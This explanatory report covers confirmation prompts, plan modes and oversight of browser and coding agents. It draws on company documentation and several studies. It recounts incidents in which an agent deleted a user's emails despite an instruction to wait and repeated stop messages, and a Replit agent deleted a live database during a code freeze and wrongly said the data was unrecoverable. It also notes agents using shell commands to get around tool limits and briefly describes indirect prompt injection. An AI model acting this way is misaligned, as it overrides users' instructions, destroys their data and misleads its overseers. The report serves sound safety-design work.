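ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it could use only public websites that needed no sign-in or payment. By November, OpenAI allowed it on sites that need a sign-in. The browser now asks the user to confirm any action that may be difficult to undo or that could commit them to something, for example financially or legally. By default it also asks before visiting a new website, but permission to visit a site doesn't cover consequential actions there.

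The user logs in through a secure form whose contents the model cannot see. The agent can then use the session for later tasks until it expires. A traveller who logs in to a hotel site to check one reservation may therefore give the agent access to the account for weeks.

Auto browse, Google's agent in Chrome, starts with a plan preview. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* advises users to check that the agent has understood the request and their personal information. It also warns that the agent chooses which sites to use and may share that information with those sites, so a person who approves the plan may be agreeing to send data to sites they haven't seen. During the task, the user confirms sensitive steps, including purchases, messages and visits to banking or medical sites, according to Dataconomy's *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's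 new AI agents* (2025).

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood in August 2026, describes Manual, Auto and Skip modes. Manual and Auto work much as they do in Claude Code, except that in an older version of the side panel, the agent in Manual mode proposes a plan and then works within it. Auto is the default in the newer panel. In Skip mode, nothing checks the agent's actions. In every mode, Anthropic forbids the agent to make purchases, create accounts or delete anything permanently, and requires it to get explicit permission before granting authorisations or entering sensitive information. Anthropic does not explain how this permission requirement fits with its statement that the agent never pauses to ask in Skip mode.

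| Action | OpenAI's cloud browser | Google's auto browse | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Asks first | Asks first, or has the user finish it | Never does it |
| Permanent deletion | Asks first | Asks if it treats the step as sensitive | Never does it |
| Message | Asks if it is hard to reverse or creates a commitment | Asks first | Depends on the mode |
| Login | Has the user fill in a secure form | Asks to use the saved password | Asks before entering sensitive information |

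Ordinary emails are not on Anthropic's lists, so in Auto mode the agent could email an itinerary to six colleagues without asking the user first. Anthropic advises users to "stay close" when money, messages or important files are involved, but does not require it.

OpenAI's current rules for the cloud browser do not require the user to watch. The agent can keep working after the user has closed the computer, and pauses when it needs an answer. This is more convenient, but the user must rely on the agent to recognise when to ask. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer sometimes could not take over even when the agent asked, in some cases because the interface had frozen.

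### Who decides that an action is consequential

In Operator, the model that carried out the task also decided when to request the user's confirmation. OpenAI (2025) trained a later version of it on examples that showed when to do so. A trained model can recognise a purchase on a website its developers never saw, even if the button just reads "Continue". But a model that mistakes this button for a link to the next page will place the order without requesting confirmation. An attacker may also be able to influence both what the model does and whether it requests confirmation. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says the primary new threat to agentic browsers is indirect prompt injection, in which web content contains instructions that mislead the agent.

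Google adds checks outside the model that plans the actions. SecurityWeek reported that some of these checks apply fixed rules and others use a model, and that both kinds can trigger a confirmation. A separate check may catch a purchase that the agent has misread, although a confusing page could mislead both the agent and the check.

A fixed list, like Anthropic's ban on purchases, is easier for users to learn and plan around, but the system still has to recognise when a particular click is a purchase. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple click becomes risky when it confirms a destructive operation. A ban that relies on training can also fail. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of forbidden high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the later version of Operator.

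### How often agents ask when they should

An agent can fail to ask for confirmation before a consequential action, or it can ask unnecessarily. OpenAI measured the first error with "confirmation recall", which is how often the agent asked for confirmation when it was needed.

| Date | Agent | Confirmation recall | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator, based on GPT-4o | 92% | 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action |
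| May 2025 | Operator, based on o3 | 94% | The same test |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | Size not given |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives ChatGPT agent a July score of 91.0% and the two versions of Operator 90.8% and 92.1%. Both versions of Operator had scored higher earlier, so the test or its scoring had probably changed, and the July score does not show that agents got worse. OpenAI also considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were not real ones. The agent did better where mistakes matter most. In the tests, it asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, every change to sharing permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

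OpenAI ran these tests on its own products, which it has since replaced, and measured only whether the agent asked for confirmation. It estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, which would require users to catch nearly every mistake they were asked about. If users caught half, confirmations from an agent with 92% recall would prevent 46% of mistakes. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, confirmations would prevent about 12.5%.

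Confirmation recall also doesn't measure needless requests, since an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI did publish a false-alarm rate for a separate monitor that paused Operator when it suspected a prompt injection. The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. A monitor that checks every screen needs a very low false-alarm rate. At one in 300, a booking that took 60 screens would have nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm, if they occurred at random.

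### Four questions about consequences

The companies' lists differ, but their rules rest on similar concerns. OpenAI began with severity and reversibility, and now also treats data exposure as a separate reason to ask for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app asks immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the website or task. These concerns lead to four questions about any action.

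| Question | The agent can usually continue | The agent should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, easily, and the user will notice a mistake in time | No, or only at a cost or with someone else's help |
| What could a mistake cost? | Very little, or no more than a limit the user has set | Money, time or health the user has not agreed to risk |
| Does it affect other people? | Only the user will see the result | Someone else will receive it, lose something or rely on it |
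| What information does it expose? | None, or only what the recipient already has | Private information goes to a new recipient |

One answer in the right-hand column is enough reason for the agent to stop. For example, a registration form may be free but still send the user's passport number to a company they have never heard of.

Operator's mistake with the medication reminder shows why the first question includes noticing an error. Correcting the date takes seconds, but the person may miss several doses before discovering the mistake. Adding a reminder also looks like a trivial calendar edit, so a rule based only on the type of action would probably allow it without confirmation.

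The answers can also help determine which safeguard to use. A confirmation suits a payment whose amount, recipient and terms fit on one screen. Handing control to the user is better for entering a password or making a choice that depends on the user's taste. Having the user watch the agent makes more sense when many small actions can add up to harm, as when an agent reorganises a mailbox, though limiting how many emails it may change would demand less of the user.

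### The non-refundable room

Suppose the traveller to Lisbon asks for a good-value hotel near the conference. The agent finds a room at €290 for two nights with free cancellation, or €250 without a refund, and selects the cheaper rate. It fills in the traveller's details and asks whether to book the hotel for €250. The dates and price are right, so the traveller agrees. Then the organisers move the conference by a week, and the traveller loses the €250 because the agent chose the rate that saved €40.

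The agent followed the usual rule by asking before the payment. The mistake came several clicks earlier, when it selected a rate that made the later payment irreversible. Judged on its own, that click gave no reason to stop, because it cost nothing, affected nobody and sent no information, and the traveller could have changed the rate at any time before paying.

The four questions therefore have to cover what a choice will commit the user to when the task is finished. The choice of rate is consequential by that test because only one of the rates can be cancelled. The agent could show both rates when it finds them, which lets the traveller compare them, or state the cancellation terms when it asks for payment, which saves an interruption. If the agent stopped at every choice, the user would be back to approving dozens of steps. It could avoid this by stopping only when the options differ on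 one of the four questions, which would exclude a choice between identical rooms on different floors.

Claude in Chrome would leave the payment to the traveller. That gives them another chance to notice the rate, if the checkout page shows it clearly. A plan preview would probably come too early, before the agent has seen any rates.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

The hotel may also benefit from hiding the difference between the rates on its website. Designers use the term "dark patterns" for interfaces that manipulate people, for example with a pre-ticked box or a false claim that only one room is left. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents and people on 16 mock websites, each with a different dark pattern.

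The researchers first let six agents work alone. The agents avoided many of the dark patterns, often by luck, because they picked the first or cheapest option. Agents that noticed a problem didn't always act on it. Two models saw that a box for sharing information was already ticked and left it that way, and one saw an extra item in the shopping cart and went to the checkout anyway. Operator did best, avoiding 11 dark patterns by itself and stopping to ask the user in the other five tasks.

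Next, 22 people each did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on the other eight. To supervise, they watched recordings of the agent, letting the video run if they approved and skipping ahead if they disagreed. Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their detailed results avoidance rose in ten tasks, stayed at 100% in four and fell in two.

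Much of this success is probably due to Operator. In the 11 tasks it had handled safely by itself, the avoidance rate under supervision was above 90%. The five tasks in which it had stopped to ask test the supervisors better, if the recordings showed similar behaviour.

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
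| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Across these five tasks, average avoidance rose from 33% to 54%. Supervision helped, but people still accepted nearly half of the manipulations that Operator had not avoided on its own. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person could change a result by nine percentage points. The apparent decline for registration may therefore be due to chance.

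People often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This counts as avoidance, but in ordinary use the person would still have to finish the task.

Supervisors also tended to look only at what the agent was doing, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Several examined only the product the agent had selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." After supervised tasks, 66% of answers reported no awareness of a dark pattern, compared with 59% after tasks people did alone. That difference could easily be due to chance in a study this small, so the interviews are stronger evidence.

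The interviews also suggest that supervision was hard work. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions. Eight people described switching between the two and often missing actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. The researchers did not report a separate measure of workload. Participants also used fictional details, so they had less reason to concentrate than if they had been spending their own money.

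### A confirmation beside a moving screen

Supervisors almost always examined the agent's action when it asked them to confirm, for example before an order. A question can therefore bring their attention back to the agent's work, at least in a session of about an hour, but the question alone does not show them what they missed while the page was changing. Someone who watched the agent select a hotel may never have seen the refundable rate, and a prompt that repeats only the hotel and price gives them no reason to look for it.

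When the agent asks for confirmation, it should stop moving the page and keep the relevant part visible. Tang and colleagues recommend putting explanations, warnings and highlights directly on the webpage so that people don't have to compare two panels. They also suggest showing which options the agent considered and which parts of the page it inspected. Some participants wanted more say before the final click. One asked for the top three choices, and another wanted the agent to pause whenever there was a product to choose.

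Requiring users to watch the agent does little to prevent this kind of mistake. Operator's watch mode could confirm that the traveller was still on the page, but someone following the agent's cursor can still miss the other rate. A traveller who answers the cloud browser's request from a phone may not have watched at all, and will know that the room is non-refundable only if the request includes that fact or they open the page to check.

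## A deleted inbox and 290 reports of file damage

In February 2026, Summer Yue told an AI agent to wait for her approval before changing anything in her email, but it began deleting messages without asking. Yue was director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, working to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat. A browser agent may fail to recognise that an action needs confirmation, but Yue had explicitly told OpenClaw to ask.

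### "Don't action until I tell you to"

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account on his blog and described her screenshots. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, so she tried it on her real one.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. A comment in one of them described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes. The agent later wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta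 exec, deletes emails without permission*.

Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long session with a summary because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent still had the task of clearing old email but not the condition attached to it. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the same explanation and quotes Yue calling it a "rookie mistake". The article relies on her posts, and only the agent's full log could confirm the cause.

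When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The reply seems to contradict her account but doesn't disprove it, because her question had just restated the rule. A model can agree with a rule it has just read, whether or not the rule was in its context during the deletions.

Her attempts to stop the agent may have failed for a similar reason. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a message containing only "stop". No message in her screenshots contained only that word. If the commenters were right, the model interpreted "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary text, while "stop" would have halted the agent.

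### Instructions and gates

Yan opens the study of standing rules with this incident as an example of an instruction that the software did not enforce. An instruction in a conversation is text that the model reads with everything else and must apply again at every step. The instruction fails if it drops out of the session, if the model overlooks it, or if the model instead follows a contrary instruction in an email or web page.

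A gate is a check in the program that carries out the agent's actions. The model can propose deleting 50 emails, but the program won't delete them unless the user approves. A gate still works after compaction because it does not depend on what remains in the model's context.

OpenClaw already had an approval check for commands, which the January version of its *Exec approvals* (2026) compares to a safety interlock. A command runs only if the settings, a list of permitted commands and any required user approval all allow it. If the program cannot show a prompt, it refuses the command by default. According to the May version, commands run without approval unless the user tightens the settings. Neither version shows how Yue had configured her agent in February, but evidently no approval check prevented the deletions.

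After the incident, the agent saved a rule in its memory file to show a plan and get approval before acting. VelvetShark, a guide to OpenClaw's memory, attributes the failure to the original instruction existing only in the conversation. The saved rule addresses this because text in the memory file survives compaction, but the model itself still has to apply the rule. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to the rule files that users write for coding agents, which they consider no better than asking the agent to promise to behave.

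Yue wanted only suggestions, so she could have given the agent permission to read her mailbox but not to delete from it. It then could not have deleted her emails, even if it forgot her instructions.

A gate also has to cover every route to the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes agents that used a shell command to display a file they could not read with their built-in tool. A gate on the "delete" button would do little to stop an agent that could delete the same emails by typing a command.

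### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the investor and software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the code. The agent deleted his live database anyway, and had also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

Both the freeze and the directive were instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to sandbox settings that allowed a development task to write to production data. Fortune (2025) reported that after the deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases. With that separation, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development copy.

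The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, and Vanlightly reports that Lemkin tried it against the agent's advice and got his data back. An agent is therefore an unreliable source for telling users whether an action can be undone.

### What 290 reports contain

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub, where users report software faults, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security vulnerabilities. The collection excludes duplicates and cases in which the user explicitly asked for the destructive action.

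Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone. The researchers read 100 reports to develop a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

They traced each report to the model, the program that runs its actions, the user's review, or more than one of these. User review played a part in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions ran with automatic approval, often because users had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. The two counts total 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

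The larger number mostly reflects actions that nobody reviewed, rather than actions that someone reviewed carelessly. The researchers attribute the lack of review to the hundreds of prompts that a session can produce, which fits what other studies have found about approval fatigue. The smaller number may be an underestimate. Someone who approved a harmful command without understanding it may report only what the agent did, and people use a fault tracker more to complain about the product than to admit that they approved the command.

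The reports also cannot show how often any of this happens, because they omit damage that nobody noticed or reported and every harmful action that a user refused. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but nobody can infer which is safer without knowing how much people used each.

In the study, models failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 reports. In 28 of these, the instruction had dropped out of a long session, as Yue believes hers did. In 38, the model ignored an instruction, and some reports involved both problems. Better memory would help only with forgotten instructions.

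### Why "python3 setup.py" gives no basis for a decision

Many Python packages include a file called `setup.py` that installs them. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks the same whether the file copies a few folders or sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

To tell safe requests from dangerous ones, a person needs information from outside the prompt, such as the file's contents or where it came from. Without it, they do no better than someone who refuses at random, however carefully they read the prompt.

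Opening the file may not be enough either. The study gives the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that builds a Rust program. If the project relies on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the key the developer uses to log in to other computers and change the developer's shell settings. To catch this, the developer would have to inspect code in every package the project uses.

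A prompt can also show too much. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt displayed a script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user only needed to know that one word in one file would change.

### What a prompt should show

Suppose an agent has downloaded a package and wants to run its `setup.py`. The table gives invented examples of what the confirmation prompt could contain, with the evidence that each kind of information helps people decide.

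| Information | Example | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | `python3 setup.py` | Exact details of actions went with fewer unsafe approvals |
| Effect | Adds 14 files and changes your shell settings | No separate test |
| Diff | The line it adds to your shell settings | A survey found that people who inspect diffs approve some actions more carefully |
| Reversibility | You can undo the file changes, but not an upload | No separate test |
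| Consequence of the sequence | The script comes from a site you told the agent to avoid | Fewest unsafe approvals, but no clear gain over a plain log |

The exact command matters because it is what will run. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw an action's exact details, including recipients and file names, approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, compared with 55.0% for those who saw only a short description. The details of a shell command may help less, especially for people who cannot read one.

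A description of the effect is easier to understand, but if the agent writes it, any mistake the agent makes about the effect will appear in the description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a system called YoloFS that records the actual effect instead. YoloFS runs the command but keeps its changes separate from the real files. It then lists every file that the command added, modified, deleted or renamed, and the user decides whether to keep the changes. For a malicious `setup.py`, that list could include a new login key for the attacker, which nothing in the command would suggest.

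YoloFS cannot take back a secret that the agent has already read and sent, so it asks the user before allowing access to sensitive places. It asks about the file instead of the command, since a user who cannot judge whether `cargo build` is safe may well know whether it should read their login key.

In the researchers' tests, agents using YoloFS could see the effects of their commands. They noticed and undid hidden damage in eight of 11 tasks, and the changes in the other three were still pending review. The tests don't show whether people would spot a harmful change in the list.

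Diffs suit text edits because the user has to judge the change itself. They are less useful when one action affects hundreds of items. For a mailbox, a count and a list of senders would help the user more than the full text of every deleted email.

Information about whether an action can be undone should come from the system that would have to restore the data. Even "you can undo this with Git" may be false, because Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, does not track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which often include the sensitive ones. Among damaging or exploitable cases with known outcomes in the 290 reports, 40% involved at least partly permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

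### Showing what earlier steps add up to

Hossain and colleagues designed their fullest display for actions that look harmless until the user knows how the agent prepared them, such as sending a file built from raw invoice rows to an auditor who should receive only totals. A single statement directly above the buttons identifies the source of the file's data and explains that sending the file would give the auditor those data. Links lead to the earlier steps that support the statement. The display does not label the action a violation, so the user must judge whether it is one.

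To write the statement, software keeps a record of where each file came from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent used to make it, even if the agent copied only part of a source. Before an action, the software compares this history with the user's restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when the record is incomplete, rather than assuming that the action is safe.

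The researchers made sure that the statements the volunteers saw were correct, and tested the software separately, without people. It raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and classified six as unknown. When the software could also block actions, two small models carried out unauthorised actions in 13 of 240 runs containing an attack, down from 110. They completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks, instead of 214.

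These results depend on the software having a complete record of what the agent does. When the researchers removed part of that record, the share of violations it detected, among those that relied on earlier steps, fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. Nobody has yet tested whether people notice when a confident statement is wrong. Hossain and colleagues call for that test because people who trust the statement may stop checking the evidence behind it.

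The display also did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps, where it should have been most useful. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with the combined statement and seven of 30 with a plain log. One sentence may be too short to explain a file that passed through three others, though 30 decisions are too few to be sure.

### The time it takes to read

Fuller prompts take longer to read, and people who already skip short prompts may skip long ones too. Hossain and colleagues measured reading time, how well people understood the request, and how demanding they found the work.

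| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Plain log | 32.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The combined consequence took about five seconds less to read than the log, which contained the same facts, so good organisation can save some time. But the combined consequence still took twice as long to read as the short description, and people found it much more demanding. At these speeds, a coding task with 40 prompts would require 22 minutes of reading with the combined consequence and 11 with the short description.

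The volunteers had no other work to finish, so their results show what people can do when they read the fuller prompt, but not whether a developer with a deadline would read it and benefit from the extra information.

The extra reading is easier to justify when more of the requests are dangerous. With the combined display, people took about 17 seconds longer per request than with the short description and stopped about 31 more of every 100 dangerous requests. If one request in 100 is dangerous, that is about 90 extra minutes of reading for each additional dangerous action stopped, and if one in ten is dangerous, it is about nine minutes. This assumes that people read just as carefully when danger is rare, which is doubtful.

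Fuller prompts therefore need a filter that removes the safe requests first. Wang and colleagues propose letting low-risk actions run and asking only about risky ones, but they have not tested this on users. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and send people the cases it classifies as unknown, with a note of what is missing. Their experiment did not test this either.

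YoloFS reduces interruptions by leaving most of the review until the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as before, and made fewer requests to the user. But the list to review could be long, and someone who wants the finished work has a reason to accept it without reading it.

Grouping related actions could shorten the list and give users less to read. For an inbox like Yue's, one enforced prompt could cover the whole batch: "Move 412 emails to the trash. 37 are unread. You asked me to suggest deletions only." The user could open the list of emails from the prompt, but its last sentence would already be enough reason to refuse.

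## Plan modes and the approval of a plan before work starts

Summer Yue told her agent to make suggestions and wait, but the software didn't force it to wait. In plan mode, the program itself blocks changes until the user approves a plan.

### From request to approved plan

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a password-reset page to a website. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, as it stood in September 2026, the work would go like this:

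1. The developer turns on plan mode with a keystroke, or types `/plan` before the request.
2. The agent reads files and runs shell commands to explore the project, while Claude Code blocks edits. If auto mode is available, its reviewer normally checks the exploratory commands. Otherwise, the developer gets a prompt for any command that is not on a built-in read-only list.
3. The agent writes a plan and presents it.
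4. The developer approves the plan, asks for changes, or opens it in a text editor and rewrites it.
5. After approval, Claude Code leaves plan mode and the agent starts editing.

The option the developer chooses when approving a plan also sets the agent's permissions, and so how closely the developer supervises the work. "Yes, and use auto mode" leaves later checks to the automatic reviewer, while "Yes, manually approve edits" keeps the prompts. Where auto mode is unavailable, the first option becomes "Yes, auto-accept edits", which lets the agent edit, move or delete files in the project folder without asking. "No, keep planning" lets the developer tell the agent what to change.

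Claude Code does not enforce the block on edits during planning in one case, when the developer started the session with the option to bypass permission checks. Only the agent's instructions then keep it from making edits.

Other coding tools set different limits on the agent during planning. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a stricter mode that removes the agent's built-in tools for editing files and running terminal commands. But the agent keeps every tool that connects it to outside services, and some of those may be able to make changes there. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar read-only stage, in which the agent can also ask clarifying questions before it proposes a plan.

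### The case for approving a plan

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype in which a team of agents browses the web, writes code and handles files. They argue that when the user and the agents plan together, the user puts in more effort at the start of a task and less later. In Claude Code, a developer who approves a plan and switches to auto mode makes one decision instead of what might have been dozens.

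A plan also lets users catch misunderstandings while they are easy to fix. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The request is clear and looking on Amazon is a reasonable plan, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can correct it in a few words. Without a plan, they might not notice the mistake until the wrong charger arrives.

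In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) interviewed a participant who had used an agent that people could check only at the end. The result was far from what the participant wanted, and they thought an earlier stop would have let them clarify their intentions. This supports any early check, including one partway through the work.

How much time a plan review saves depends on the length of the task. When Magentic-UI worked alone on live websites, its unsuccessful attempts took a median of 237 seconds, about twice as long as its successful ones. Someone who studies a plan for two minutes to avoid a four-minute failure gains little, unless the failed attempt would also have cost money or sent a message. A two-minute review is worthwhile before a task that takes an agent three hours.

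The last benefit is that the user knows what to expect. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that this lets people monitor the agent less closely, which helps only if the agent follows the plan.

### Writing the plan together

Gemini Deep Research, Google's agent for compiling reports from web sources, shows its plan before it starts and writes a new one if the user comments. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of involvement corrective, because the user fixes the agent's work instead of developing the plan with it. Magentic-UI and Cocoa give the user a larger part in planning.

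In Magentic-UI, a plan is a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit, regenerate or discuss it, and work begins when they press "Accept". The agents can ask the user for help during the task, and the user can pause them or take over the browser. If the coordinating agent decides that the plan no longer works, it drafts another and asks for approval again.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested this with simulated users, language models playing the part of a person. The agents alone completed 30.3% of 162 questions that require web searches and file handling. They completed 42.6% with a simulated user built on a stronger model, and 51.9% with one that had private information about each task, including a plan written by a human.

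These gains cannot be credited to planning alone, because the simulated user commented on the plan, helped when the agents got stuck and supplied an answer when they had none. In the best-performing setup, it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, which could account for much of the nearly 22-percentage-point improvement.

Twelve people then used Magentic-UI for an hour each, on tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven of them edited plans, usually to add a personal preference. Four remarked that the agents followed the plan faithfully, while three were disappointed that the agents ignored their changes. Five found the plans wordy or thought that single steps contained too much. One said they were lenient with plans because, as a first-time user, they did not know exactly how the system worked. This is a problem for any plan preview, because the newcomers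 who have the most to learn from it have little basis for judging it.

Cocoa applies the idea to scientific research. The plan sits inside the researcher's project document, and the researcher assigns each step to the agent or to themselves. For example, the agent might search for papers, the researcher might add some it missed, and the agent might then summarise the full set. Either can revise the remaining steps after seeing a result, and the researcher can rerun a step.

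Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat-based agent in a laboratory study of 16 researchers. Participants could steer Cocoa better and found it no harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the work explicitly. Cocoa does not ask users to approve, all at once, steps that nobody can judge yet, but the researcher has to stay involved, which suits a literature review better than a hotel booking.

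### Why users reject 39% of plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to take a single action. It presents the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but there are at least two other explanations.

Developers plausibly read plans more closely, because a plan comes once per task, in ordinary language, and often at the developer's request. Someone who turns on plan mode has already decided that the task deserves some thought, so the 39% may come from more careful people or harder tasks than the 3% does. But Anthropic has not published reading times or any other direct measure of attention.

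Plans also contain more to disagree with. Suppose a developer objects to 3% of the decisions in a plan, the same rate as for single commands, and rejects the whole plan if they object to any part. A plan with *n* independent decisions then has a 1 − 0.97ⁿ chance of rejection, which is 14% for five decisions and about 39% for 16. A plan to add a password-reset page could easily contain 16 decisions about files, wording, libraries and tests, so the gap in rejection rates could arise even if people paid no more attention to each decision than to a single command.

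Finally, users ordinarily ask for a revision by rejecting the plan. The developer who wants the reset link to expire after an hour instead of a day selects "No, keep planning" and types the change. If every rejected plan eventually led to an approved one, a 39% rejection rate would mean about two revisions for every three approved plans, which might reflect productive discussion. Developers can also comment when they refuse a command, but a command usually has less to revise than a design.

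All three explanations may be partly right. The button's role in revision is the best documented of the three because it is part of the interface. Anthropic could help tell the explanations apart by reporting how many rejections came with a requested change, what people changed, and how the rejection rate varied with plan length.

The 39% figure, like an approval rate, does not show whether users catch flawed plans. Users might reject sound plans over matters of taste and approve every plan with a serious mistake. The edits in the Magentic-UI study were mostly about taste. Testing whether users catch flaws requires giving them plans with known flaws, as the Plan-Then-Execute experiment did.

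An agent can also write a plan that reads well and then fail the task. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had a language model grade agents' plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3. When one agent received its own plan as text, its plans averaged 2.84, but it completed only 48% of the tasks. In the arrangements they graded, the correlation between a plan's grade and the agent's success never exceeded 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Most grades were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a correlation, and human reviewers might judge plans better than the model did. Still, finding nothing wrong with a plan gives a reader only weak grounds for expecting the agent to complete the task.

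### How closely agents follow a plan

Two studies from 2026 measured how far agents depart from a plan. In both, the agent received the plan as text and no user had approved it, so the results show the effect of the plan alone.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix the code and check the fix. The researchers scored each run on three measures:

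- coverage, the share of planned phases that the agent carried out
- order, the share of phases that first appeared in the planned sequence
- fidelity, which falls when the agent adds phases of its own

The overall score is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and submits the result without any tests scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall.

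Agents varied widely in how closely they followed the plan. Even when the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, GPT-5 mini carried out less than three-quarters of its phases on average in the runs that solved the bug. Devstral-small carried out nearly all of the phases but added others. DeepSeek-R1 covered 61% of the phases in its successful runs and 28% in the rest. The reminders made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely and helped all four models fix more bugs.

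Much of the behaviour came from habits probably acquired in training. Devstral-small tended to reproduce the bug before fixing it, even when the plan put the fix first. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs, which may have been sensible. Agents sometimes solved a bug without a plan but failed with the standard one, because the plan led them to write a faulty test and keep working to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues therefore advise against treating strict compliance as a goal in itself.

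They also found that removing the reproduction or checking phase from a plan could hurt performance more than giving the agent no plan at all. A developer who deletes a step that looks redundant may therefore be removing something the model relies on. Adding sensible phases early in the work sometimes hurt performance too.

Oota and colleagues studied plans that agents had written for themselves. They counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out every step the researchers could check, in order, even if it took other actions in between. On household tasks, one set of web tasks and coding, 12–45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model, compared with 42–68% on another set of web tasks. Agents followed longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

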